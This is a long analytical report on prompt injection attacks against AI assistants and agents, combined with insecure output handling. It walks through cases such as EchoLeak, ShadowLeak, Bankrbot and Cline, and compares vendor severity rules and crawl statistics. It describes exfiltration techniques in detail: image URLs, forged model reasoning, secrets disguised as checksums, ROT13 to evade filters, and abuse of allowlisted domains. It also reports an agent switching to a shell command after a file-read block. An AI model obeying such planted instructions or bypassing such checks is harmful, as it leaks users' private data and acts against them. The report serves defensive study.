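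Microsoft also gives each flaw a severity label, such as critical or important, that is separate from its CVSS score. It labelled SearchLeak and CVE-2026-24299 critical despite their medium scores. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), a third Copilot flaw scored 7.1 but was labelled important, which is lower than critical.

The labels for AI products follow a table that Microsoft announced in August 2023. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) presented it as a common framework for its engineers and outside researchers. In the edition that was online in November 2024, Microsoft classified prompt injection by its result:

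- **Critical:** The attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user, and the victim does not have to do anything.
- **Important:** The attacker can do the same, but the victim has to click at least once.
- **Content-related issue:** The attacker can only influence what the model writes. Microsoft assesses such reports separately, under its principles for responsible AI.

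By this table, SearchLeak should have been rated important, because it needed a click. Microsoft calls the table a guideline and says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so it may have made an exception. Or it may have revised the table since.

Google's rules for paying outside researchers make a similar distinction. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a reward programme for flaws in Google's AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek reports that the programme excludes prompt injection as such but pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for one that extracts sensitive data. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of qualifying attacks: an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises a person's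 email and sends the summary to the attacker.

Vendors have good reason to judge injections by their results. Any product that uses a language model to read strangers' text can be misled to some extent, so a vendor that treated every misleading reply as a security flaw would receive a stream of reports about flaws it could not fix. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which are older, make a related distinction between security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, and abuse risks, which are often inherent in a feature and call for protective measures. Security teams have also long rated combinations by their worst result. Microsoft states that if a Windows flaw becomes a more serious kind of vulnerability when combined with a feature that is working as designed, it rates the flaw as the more serious kind.

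But these rules limit what a list of serious flaws can show. Microsoft gives a severity label to an injection that steals data or performs an action, but not to one that changes only a reply's wording. An injection can steal data or perform an action only if some component gives the model's output an effect. If every serious injection flaw on a list involves such a component, that is partly because flaws without one don't qualify as serious.

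This objection does not undermine the claim that the combination causes the harm, because that claim rests on how individual attacks work, not on how vendors label them. An attack can also meet the rules without the component having been careless. Microsoft's table would also cover an injection that tricked an attentive user into approving a harmful action after a proper warning. In the documented cases, though, the check was usually missing or incomplete.

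Counting serious flaws cannot show how much weak output handling raises the risk. That would require comparing products that have the weakness with similar products that do not, including products where injections failed. Vendors' lists of flaws leave out most failed injections and the harm that injections do by misleading people, so they may make the combination look more important than it is.

### Injections on the public web

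*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest count of planted instructions. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Many of the phrases told a model to ignore its previous instructions. The search produced 27,860 matches. Two reviewers examined these in groups of similar matches, removed tutorials, news articles and other innocent uses, and confirmed 12,075 injections.

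The paper's headline figure is larger, at about 15,300 injections, and its abstract attributes them all to an analysis of 1.2 billion web addresses. But 3,312 of them came from searches for the same kinds of phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. A targeted search like this finds more examples but doesn't show how common they are. In the Common Crawl results alone, 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages contained injections, or about one in 124,000.

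Site operators had put about 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Only 220 were in comments or other user posts, the route that matters most to someone running a support bot or an issue sorter. The researchers inferred the following aims for the full set of 15,387. The figures add up to more than the total because one injection can have several aims.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
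|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing text or personal information | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract data | 13 |

The disruptive group includes 157 attempts to run a command, such as one that deletes database tables. At most 170 injections, or 1.1%, therefore tried to steal data or run a command. Nine of the 13 that sought data asked for the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and Microsoft's table lists extracting system prompts as out of scope. Most of the people who planted these texts seem to have wanted to annoy, block or detect automated readers, which they could do even if other software handled the model's output safely.

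#### Whether models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. They asked each model to summarise the affected page, presented in four formats, for 5,200 trials in total. The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Small open models did so in 4.2% of trials and closed commercial models in 0.6%.

The models followed hidden instructions in 3.9% of trials when the researchers stripped the page down to plain text, because the instructions then looked like any other sentence. The rate was 0.2% when the models received the raw server response, which preserves the page's code. That rate was low partly because more than a quarter of the raw-response trials ended in an error, usually when the page was too long for the model. In six trials, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

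Even a 0.6% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had that chance of working, an attacker would need about 111 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because some texts never work on a given model and an attacker can improve texts that nearly work. The trials also could not measure how often an injection would do damage, because the models only wrote summaries and had no tools.

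#### What the crawl could miss

The researchers acknowledge that the count is a minimum for injections on public pages. Their search phrases would miss unfamiliar wording, most other languages and instructions inside images. A site can also show its injection only to AI systems, as Paul's fictitious coffee shop did for Claude, so an ordinary crawler never receives it.

More importantly, the crawl could not reach private channels such as email, calendar invitations and bank transfers. The phrase search would probably have missed EchoLeak's email even on a public page, because the email was worded like a request to a person. The survey therefore provides little information about the attacks that had the most serious effects in researchers' tests.

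Khodayari and colleagues found evidence that planting instructions in web pages has become routine. In their data, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, which suggests that people copy them. Among the affected Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. They also cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not estimate what share of the web was affected, so the rise has no baseline.

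### Demonstrations and victims

Most of the well-documented attacks that combine prompt injection with insecure output handling are researchers' demonstrations, and there is no public evidence that criminals used them. The exceptions are the attacks on Cline and Bankrbot, which had real victims, although nobody has proven that the injected issue led to the token theft at Cline.

The attacks on Cline and Bankrbot left public traces, in the npm registry and on a blockchain. A successful leak from Copilot would have left traces mainly in logs that outsiders cannot see, and the employee might not have noticed it. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety for email assistants than it would be for payment bots.

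Incident databases do not solve this problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels its entries as incidents or hazards. Its entry *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) covers a flaw with no known victim, so a simple count of entries would mix demonstrations with real losses. CVEfeed's automated page on SearchLeak is also misleading. It lists one public exploit on GitHub, but according to its own description, the linked repository is an archive of technology news digests.

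Counting CVEs is no easier. Microsoft gives its Copilot flaws the same title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and a one-sentence description that reveals almost nothing about the method. The official weakness categories aren't a reliable guide either, because Microsoft's choice of category can change and similar flaws can be categorized differently. In February 2026 EchoLeak's record moved from a category for command injection to a broader one for unsafe output to a downstream component. The Copilot record reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) also uses the broader category, but SearchLeak, which worked in much the same way, has the narrower one. Both categories also include flaws in ordinary software that contains no language model.

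EPSS, an automated public scoring system, estimates the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit a CVE within the next 30 days, but not whether those attempts would succeed. It gave EchoLeak a probability of well under 1% in July 2025 and about 7% on 16 November 2026. The later score was higher than for 94% of CVEs, although Microsoft had repaired the flaw on its own servers about eighteen months earlier. People might still try the old attack, but it will fail if the repair works.

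The totals needed to calculate how common the combination is, or how often attacks succeed, are missing. The first calculation requires knowing how many products read strangers' text and also act on the model's output without an adequate check. The second requires the number of attempted attacks, including those that a classifier blocked or a model ignored. Vendors may have some of this information for their own services, but Microsoft and OpenAI have not published it for the attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT.

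Existing studies measure one part of the combination at a time. Rall and colleagues measured how often models followed planted instructions, and Kaya and colleagues measured how often online shops exposed their chatbots to strangers' text. Other researchers look for unsafe output handling in program code. *Make agent defeat agent* (2025), a paper that Khodayari and colleagues cite, is about automatically detecting "taint-style" flaws in agents, in which untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation without a sufficient check. Such a tool can count flaws in the programs it examines, but it can't count attacks on the people who use them.

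Multiplying the results of such studies would not give a reliable rate for the combination, because the two weaknesses may not be independent. A developer who lets a chatbot read customers' reviews without considering who wrote them may also be more likely to display its replies without escaping them. Kaya and colleagues' sample would be suitable for testing this. For each shop whose chatbot reads third-party text, a tester with the owner's permission could plant a harmless tag in a review and check whether the page displays the tag as text or treats it as markup.

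## What the cases share, where they differ, and why the combination recurs

The table compares the main cases. "Demonstrated" means researchers made the attack work in a test, and "occurred" means it had real victims.

| Case | Where the attacker's text entered | Sink | Whose authority | What the victim had to do | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Browser loading an image | Employee | Ask Copilot a question | Demonstrated |
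| SearchLeak | Link containing a search | Browser loading an image | Employee | Click the link | Demonstrated |
| Quarkslab's test | Attacker's own chat | Administrator's browser | Administrator | Open a saved chat | Demonstrated |
| Lenovo | Attacker's own chat | Support agent's browser | Support agent | Open a customer's chat | Partly demonstrated |
| Bank assistant | Invoice or payment reference | Customer's browser | Customer | Ask about a payee or transactions | Fully demonstrated only for the invoice |
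| Semantic Kernel search | Prompt to the agent | Python's `eval()` | Agent's server | Nothing | Demonstrated |
| Semantic Kernel download | Prompt to the agent | Host computer's disk | Agent's host computer | Sign in to Windows | Demonstrated |
| ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent | Email | Tool that opens web addresses | User | Use ChatGPT with a connected mailbox | Demonstrated |
| Gemini | Calendar invitation | Calendar | User | Ask about the day's meetings | Demonstrated |
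| Claudy Day | Link with hidden text | File upload | User | Open the link and press Enter | Demonstrated |
| ServiceNow | Support ticket | Agent that edits records | Administrator | Ask an agent to sort the ticket | Demonstrated |
| Cline | Issue title | Shell | Project's workflow | Install the release | Occurred |
| Bankrbot | Post addressed to Grok | Payment bot | Grok's account | Nothing | Occurred |

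The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) treats the harm to Grok's wallet as real, not potential. For Cline, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says only that someone "reportedly" exploited the issue-sorting workflow. That caution is right because nobody has proved how the token was stolen.

In every row, the attacker got text into a model's input, and another component acted on the output with someone else's authority. The cases share this pattern partly by definition, because an injection usually counts as serious only if some component acts on the output. They are more useful for learning which check was missing and why.

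Most victims did nothing unusual. Only SearchLeak, Claudy Day and Quarkslab's test required someone to open a link the attacker had prepared, so teaching employees to avoid suspicious links would not have stopped most of these attacks.

### Dangerous content and unauthorised actions

One question divides the cases: would the output still have been harmful if the right person had asked for it?

In six cases, the output was dangerous regardless of who requested it, so the next program could have treated it as plain text or rejected it without knowing anything about the attacker. One chatbot's reply contained a script that steals an administrator's cookie, and the Lenovo and bank replies also contained scripts. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the output included image addresses containing private text. In Semantic Kernel's hotel search, it was Python code supplied as a city name.

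In the other seven rows, the output was a valid action that the wrong person had caused. Deep Research is supposed to open web pages, Gemini to create calendar events and Bankrbot to send money. The transfer from Grok's wallet would have been fine if the wallet's owner had wanted it. Semantic Kernel's file download is the most borderline case, since a list of permitted folders would have stopped it, but the computer's owner could have had a legitimate reason to save a program in the Startup folder.

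Similar data thefts can require different repairs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) groups EchoLeak and ShadowLeak together because each combined an indirect injection with access to private accounts and a request sent from the vendor's own servers. That grouping is useful for tracing the data but less useful for choosing a repair. Copilot's page could have displayed the image address as text and lost only a picture, whereas Deep Research has to open addresses to do its job.

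A programmer who wants to stop dangerous content needs to know only what the output contains and how the next program will interpret it. Stopping an unauthorised action also requires knowing who caused it, and a model's output does not reliably show that once the model has read text from several people. Grok's sentence to Bankrbot, for example, would have looked the same whether xAI or a stranger had prompted it.

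Both cases with real victims, Cline and Bankrbot, involved unauthorised actions, but two cases are too few to show that such attacks are the more dangerous kind.

### Why models follow text from strangers

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the familiar comparison with SQL injection has misled developers. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the two have different causes. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data as separate operations, so parameterised queries can keep them apart. A language model has no such division, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

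From this he concludes that training a model to favour its instructions, or marking some of the text as data, only adds a distinction between instructions and data on top of a technology that lacks one. These measures can make attacks harder but may never stop them completely.

The argument is sound about what the architecture guarantees, but a program that predicts tokens might still learn to treat a passage differently according to its label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether current models have learned to do this.

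#### Measuring who the model thinks is speaking

The software around a chat model labels each stretch of its input with a role. The five roles in the study are the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning, its answer, and the result of a tool call. Makers train their models to give these roles different authority. For example, a model should use a web page that arrives as a tool result as information, but should not follow instructions in it.

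To see whether the labels work, the researchers took ordinary passages of web text and wrapped each one in the labels for all five roles in turn. For every token, a model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state *h*. The researchers trained a simple classifier to guess the role from *h*. Because the passages were identical in every role, the classifier could learn only what the labels did to the model's internal state. For the user role, its result is a probability that the researchers call Userness:

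Userness = P(user | *h*)

They then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and labelled them as tool results. If the labels had governed how the models represented the text, Userness should have dropped to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88% across four open models, which suggests that the models internally represented text that sounded like a user much as they represented text that came from one.

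Style also outweighed labels for the model's own reasoning. In a short conversation about gardening, the classifier identified the reasoning with an average probability of 85% when the labels were correct, 83% when the researchers removed them, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's.

#### From confusion to obedience

The researchers next gave an agent a shell and a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained a hidden command to upload the file, written to look as if it came from the user. Most models followed the command in 0–2% of attempts, though one small open model did so in 26%. The researchers then added a passage imitating the model's reasoning, with the conclusion that the upload was acceptable. The success rate rose to 56–70%.

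The forged reasoning did not have to be plausible to work. In separate tests, which used harmful questions instead of web pages, the researchers forged reasoning that justified helping on absurd grounds, such as the user wearing a green shirt. These forgeries worked in 60% of attempts, compared with 63% for those with plausible reasons. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the model's characteristic phrasing, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

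For ordinary injections, they wrapped one upload command in 212 templates, some of which simply stated that the following text came from the user. They made 1,000 attempts and grouped them by the command's Userness. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

This is good evidence that models judge a speaker partly by style and that attackers can exploit it, but it doesn't show that confusion about the speaker is enough for an attack to succeed. Most models refused the plain fake command, although it was written to sound like a user. Ye and colleagues attribute such refusals to models having memorised familiar attacks. The templates also differed in more than the apparent speaker, so some may have been more persuasive for other reasons. The researchers found that Userness predicted success even among templates with the same claimed role, which reduces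 this worry but doesn't remove it.

They used the classifier only on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. Newer systems may do better. Willison reports a test commissioned by Anthropic in July 2026, in which all 720 injection attempts failed against three recent Claude models running in Claude Code's auto mode, though he wants independent confirmation.

#### What a perfect reader would have prevented

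If a model always correctly identified who wrote each passage and never followed instructions from outsiders, it would have ignored those in EchoLeak's email, the emails to ChatGPT, the calendar invitation, the bank payment and the ServiceNow ticket.

A model that trusted the labels on its input would have made no difference to the Quarkslab, Lenovo and hotel-search attacks, because the attacker was the user. Grok also did what a user openly asked when it translated the Morse code. In SearchLeak and Claudy Day, the vendor's own software presented the attacker's text as the victim's prompt. Cline's workflow pasted the issue title into the maintainers' instructions, so a model that trusted the labels would have given the title the same authority as those instructions.

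Microsoft does not say how the injected prompt would reach an agent in the file-download attack. Even if that attack is counted, a model that could always tell its user's instructions from the text it was given to read would have stopped the attacks in at most six of the thirteen rows. The model's inability to do so therefore cannot be the only root cause, although it explains why an email from a stranger can make an assistant act.

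### One reply, many interpreters

Many different programs may interpret a model's text output. Copilot's reply went to a Markdown converter and then a browser, while Semantic Kernel put an argument supplied by the model into a line of Python. These programs give special meaning to different characters, so a string that is harmless in one can be a command in another.

Older software has this problem too, which is why OWASP gives separate escaping rules for each part of a web page. But an ordinary program can often limit what it accepts, as when a form that asks for a postcode rejects everything else. A chatbot's developer cannot restrict its replies so tightly, because users want it to write paragraphs, tables, links and code.

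An interpreter further along the path is also easy to miss. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could take the seemingly safe step of emailing the user's own inbox without approval. The emails could contain images from outside servers, so opening one could trigger web requests that sent out data, including links that let anyone download the user's files.

In Notion, a workplace application, the unexpected interpreter was a search tool. Abi Raghuram hid instructions in a PDF that told Notion's agent to put a company's client list into a web address and submit the address to the search tool. The tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, so the request sent the list to the attacker's server.

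Having many interpreters explains the cases with dangerous content well, but not much about Gemini or ServiceNow, where the calendar and the ticket system interpreted the output exactly as their developers intended.

### Did developers trust the model too much?

Microsoft (2026) compares today's agents with early web applications, whose programmers passed visitors' input straight into database queries and file operations. On this view, developers treat the model as part of their own program and forget that outsiders can influence its output. The system Quarkslab tested fits this explanation best. Its page apparently escaped users' messages but inserted the model's replies as HTML, even though a user could dictate part of a reply.

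But in several cases the developers had foreseen the danger. Copilot, Semantic Kernel and the bank's assistant all had some protection against dangerous output, and Bankr had once set its bot to ignore Grok. These checks failed because they missed a format, came too late, relied on an incomplete list of forbidden names, or were lost in a rewrite.

Excessive trust therefore explains why some applications had no check, but not why so many checks failed. The many ways to express the same command better explain those failures.

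According to David C, SQL injection was at its worst around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. After a decade of breaches, better default settings made it rare. Developers could make attacks through dangerous content similarly rare, because escaping and isolation already exist and work the same way every time. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches, but without such a dependable remedy.

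### Borrowed authority

David C suggests that developers think of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem. The deputy is a program with more privileges than the person making a request, and it is confused when that person gets it to use those privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage it can do.

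Ravia draws a similar conclusion from EchoLeak. He compares Copilot to a setuid program, which on Unix systems runs with its owner's privileges even when a less privileged user starts it. The email's sender had no right to read internal documents, but the access controls checked only the employee's permissions.

The same reasoning applies to ServiceNow's agents, which ran with an administrator's rights, and to Gemini, which could read its user's private meetings. It also applies to Bankrbot, because Grok's account had the authority to move the money. In the Quarkslab and Lenovo cases, however, the model had no authority useful to an attacker, and the target was the cookie in the reader's browser.

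Assistants often need the authority they borrow from their users. An email assistant, for example, is useless if it cannot read its user's email. Developers can restrict an assistant further, but a restriction on one tool may fail if another tool has the same access. Willison describes an attack on Google's coding program Antigravity in which a default rule kept Gemini from opening a file of secret keys with its file-reading tools. Gemini then tried a shell command, which could still read the file.

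### Permitted destinations that attackers can use

Many developers limit where an assistant can send data, but attackers have repeatedly found a permitted destination they could use. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, Teams and Bing passed requests on to the attacker's server. In Claudy Day, Anthropic's own service stored the stolen file in the attacker's account.

Another case in Willison's collection, the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, shows how varied these gaps are. Researchers entered instructions in a public form for potential customers. When an employee asked the agent about that entry, it wrote an image URL containing other customers' email addresses. Salesforce's content security policy allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired, so the researchers registered the domain and received the data.

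By default, Antigravity's browser could visit only approved domains, but these included webhook.site. That service lets anyone create a web address and read the requests sent to it, so the attacker did not need a relay or an expired domain.

All these lists named servers, but the danger depended on who could read the data after it arrived. A list that was safe when reviewed can therefore become unsafe without being edited, for example when a domain registration expires or a trusted company adds a feature that fetches outside pages.

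This explains why network restrictions failed in the cases that had them. It does not apply to ShadowLeak, because Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open, or to the Gemini attack, in which the data never left Google Calendar.

### Repairs that close one route

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that predates EchoLeak. A researcher reported it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in invisible characters. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. By January 2025, Aim's researchers had found EchoLeak, which could leak Copilot's data through an image without a click.

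In June 2025, Willison listed fourteen earlier reports of similar leaks. They ran from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT's Operator agent in February 2025 and included products from Google, Amazon, Slack, Mistral, xAI and Anthropic. Vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly.

Vendors usually just block the route by which the data left, and they have sensible reasons. The route is known from the report, the vendor can test whether the fix works, and customers lose little. Vendors cannot readily stop the model from following planted instructions, and cutting off its access to private data would remove the reason people use it. But blocking one route leaves both of these problems in place, so the next researcher only has to find another route.

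After researchers found that Amazon Q for Business could leak data through links, Amazon stopped displaying links altogether, according to *Trust No AI*. This fix removed a whole class of output instead of one way of writing it. Anthropic made a similarly broad fix when it stopped Claude's page reader from following links on the pages it had read.

Leaks return to the same product because repairs are narrow, as happened with Copilot and ChatGPT. Narrow repairs cannot account for a product's first flaw, so they do little to explain the cases of Lenovo's chatbot and Semantic Kernel.

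### No one responsible for the whole path

An attack may depend on decisions by several organisations. Anthropic's tool excluded strangers by default, but Cline's maintainers gave them access. GitHub's new rule for deleting cache entries made it easier to plant forged packages, and npm still accepted a long-lived token. Khan points out that none of the techniques was new and that the danger came from combining them. A reviewer at any one of these organisations could have found their own organisation's decision acceptable.

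The division also gives each party a reason to leave the fix to someone else. ServiceNow considered customers responsible for configuring how its agents cooperate. xAI and Bankr each had some control over Grok's wallet, but apparently neither was looking after it.

Even a single company can be inconsistent about what counts as a fault. Willison quotes a researcher who said Google had classed his report of an image leak in Antigravity as intended behaviour. But Google's page for bug hunters listed data theft through prompt injection in Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix.

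Responsibility can also go unassigned between two parts of one program, as it did with the missing login check behind AutoJack, the attack on AutoGen Studio that Microsoft (2026) described.

But the combination can occur even when one company is responsible for the whole system. Microsoft ran Copilot's page, its search and both services that relayed its data. It could have examined the whole path without asking another company, though its separate teams may have had a smaller version of the same difficulty. Divided responsibility seems to explain delays and disputes better than it explains the original mistakes.

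### Excessive privilege or the lethal trifecta?

Some analysts would attribute much of this to giving models too much power rather than to insecure output handling. CryptoSlate argues, in discussing Bankrbot, that a model can do its ordinary work while the surrounding system gives the model's output too much authority. Reddy and Gujral apply the idea to one step of EchoLeak, classing Copilot's retrieval of the stranger's email as excessive agency because it brought untrusted text into a context that held internal data.

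Excessive privilege describes the Cline case better, since its issue sorter did not need a shell. It also fits Semantic Kernel's file-download function, which the model should never have been able to call, and the ServiceNow agent that could use another agent's power to edit records. In each case, removing an ability would have stopped the attack even if nobody inspected the output.

Excessive permissions do not explain the Semantic Kernel hotel search case. The agent had one tool, for finding hotels, and needed it. It could be made to run any program because the framework used `eval()`, not because someone had granted it that permission. Lenovo's chatbot likewise needed to write replies, and that ability was enough for the attack to work.

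EchoLeak is harder to classify because Copilot had to read both incoming email and internal files to do the job Microsoft sold it for. Its access was excessive only when it was processing a stranger's email. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule he takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Applied strictly, the rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also have stopped an employee from asking Copilot to answer a customer's email using the company's internal price list.

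The lethal trifecta fits the thefts of private data better. EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent, the Gemini attack, Claudy Day and the ServiceNow test all had private data, text from an outsider and a way to get the data out. In these cases the way out was also the sink, so the trifecta and insecure output handling partly describe the same component. A developer can also apply the trifecta before anyone has found a bug. A code reviewer might have found nothing to correct in Deep Research's tool for opening pages, but a developer applying the trifecta would have flagged the agent.

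The test also misses other kinds of harm, as it did with the helpdesk's refunds. An attacker could have taken over the server of Semantic Kernel's hotel agent even if the agent's store had held only public hotel listings. Lenovo's model needed no access to secrets for its reply to steal a support agent's cookie. A developer who checked Bankrbot against the trifecta would have found strangers' text and a public blockchain but no private data, and might have approved the design.

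## Which defences stop the combination

Developers can try to prevent prompt injection by training a model to ignore planted instructions or by screening the text it reads. They can also try to contain the damage by checking what the model writes or limiting what it can reach and do. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested all four kinds of defence against one type of attack.

### The same leak in different words

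Rahman and Kim built an agent that held a made-up secret and could send data to web addresses. Its standing instructions allowed it to send the secret only to one trusted server. They asked it to summarise a web page and recorded what it tried to send. An attack counted as a success only if the agent leaked the secret after reading the page with planted instructions but not after reading a clean version.

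Ten familiar kinds of injection, such as a direct order and an instruction hidden in HTML, failed to make OpenAI's GPT-4o leak a secret in 200 trials. Eight reworded versions made sending the secret to the attacker's server look like routine data handling. One page presented the secret as a checksum that had to accompany the summary, another presented it as a configuration value, and a third gave the attacker's server a name resembling the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials across the eight versions, and in every trial of the checksum and configuration pages. Rewording also sharply raised the leak rate for four of the other five models.

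Removing the ban on disclosure from the agent's standing instructions raised GPT-4o's rate only from 31.9% to 38.1%. The model apparently treated the transfer as part of its task and so did not apply the ban to it. A longer ban, which covered signing, encoding or sending the secret "in any form", reduced the rate to zero in 120 trials. Without the phrase "in any form", the rate was 48.8%.

### Training the model and screening its input

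The researchers tested SecAlign, a published method that trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. They also tested channel separation, which passes the web page to the model through an input reserved for untrusted text. They ran these tests on one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to make the comparison fair.

| Defence | Reworded attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
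| Channel separation | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| List of permitted destinations | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

SecAlign stopped all 20 attempts to make the model print a set phrase, which is the kind of attack it was designed for. The model without SecAlign training complied every time. This protection did not carry over to an agent with a secret and a tool.

Both SecAlign and channel separation did worse than no defence. Rahman and Kim attribute this to variation between runs, which they put at about 13 percentage points. But the two runs they cite had 51 and 64 successes in 160 trials each, a difference of 8 points, so chance is a weaker explanation than they suggest. Still, one run per defence is too little to show that channel separation does harm.

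Screening the page with a second model looked much better. GPT-4o-mini, asked only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret, flagged all 80 malicious pages and no clean ones. The researchers call this an upper bound because their question described the attack. The benchmark *AutoDojo* (2026) rewrites injections to get past each defence, as an adaptive attacker would. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, blocked all of the benchmark's fixed attacks but let 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeed.

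Testing on a wider range of tasks can also reveal a defence's weaknesses. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tried to make a simulated banking agent email a customer's details to an attacker. They used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents come across planted instructions while doing everyday tasks. On its 16 banking tasks, attacks succeeded about 20% of the time against most undefended models. On GPT-4o, a detector stopped every attack, as did repeating the user's request after each tool call. The researchers then expanded the set to 48 tasks. Attacks without a defence succeeded less often, about 15% of the time, but no defence stopped them all, and the detector now prevented the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks.

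### Searching the output for a secret

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about output. They put three secrets in a chatbot's standing instructions and had another model try to extract them. In each of up to 500 rounds, the attacking model sent ten prompts, then kept and rewrote the most successful ones.

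Each defence that relied on the model or screened the input eventually failed. Written security rules failed in round 49, and the same rules placed both before and after the user's text lasted until round 277. None of these defences had leaked all three secrets after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them look much stronger. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in ordinary code, which blocked any reply containing text from the standing instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though the six runs of 5,000 it describes would total 30,000.

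That result covers only secrets leaked word for word, because the filter and the program that counted leaks both searched replies for exact text. If the chatbot had spelled a secret backwards, the filter would have let it through and the program would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoding could get past both. They tested only direct injection, and most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

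Rahman and Kim first tested a filter that blocked any request carrying a secret to an untrusted server, but GPT-4o could get past it by reversing the secret. They then made the filter undo reversal and several common encodings, and it stopped all of those. But the filter had no rule for ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet, and the secret got out in all 20 trials that used it.

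A filter that looks for the secret in outgoing messages is still easy to run and catches careless leaks, but it can't catch a message that contains no form of the secret. ZombieAgent, for example, leaked data through the model's choice of which prepared addresses to open. This got round OpenAI's rule against altering addresses.

### Limiting where data can go and who holds it

Two defences stopped every reworded attack, and neither examined the wording of the web page or the data. One was a list of permitted destinations, which blocked requests to any other server, whatever they contained. The other split the work between a planner, which chose the tool call without seeing the page, and a reader, which summarised the page without having the secret.

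The researchers say that these zeros follow largely from how they built the test. They defined a leak as a secret sent to an untrusted server, which is what the list forbade. Such a list would not have been enough against EchoLeak or Claudy Day, where the attacker used a permitted server.

With the planner and reader, the agent kept 90% of its usefulness, meaning that its summary named the page's main subjects in nine runs out of ten. The test was small, and it was easy because the planner didn't need anything from the page. The paper also contradicts itself slightly, reporting no leaks in 100 ordinary attacks on this design but later mentioning one slip by the planner.

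The experiment has other limits. The agent took only one action, so the researchers could not see whether it would retry after a refusal or send the secret in pieces. The secret had no legitimate use in the task, so leaks were easy to recognise. The models were also old or small by late 2026. When the researchers tried some of the reworded pages on the ChatGPT product instead of the bare model, the attack failed in all 48 trials, and they could not tell which safeguard stopped it.

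### How well current models resist

Newer models do resist injection better, but their published scores come from very different tests.

| Model | Attacks | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | Any success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's benchmark | Any success in 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's GPT-Red | Single attempts | 0.05% |
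| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark | Single attempts | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's Shade, against a coding agent | Single attempts | 7.03% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | One fixed message | Single attempts | 0.0% |
| Inkling 1T | One fixed message | Single attempts | 43.4% |

The benchmark figures come from Anthropic's own account of Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). According to TechFeed, Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI systems, developed the benchmark with Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI institutes, using 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic therefore helped build the test on which its model came first.

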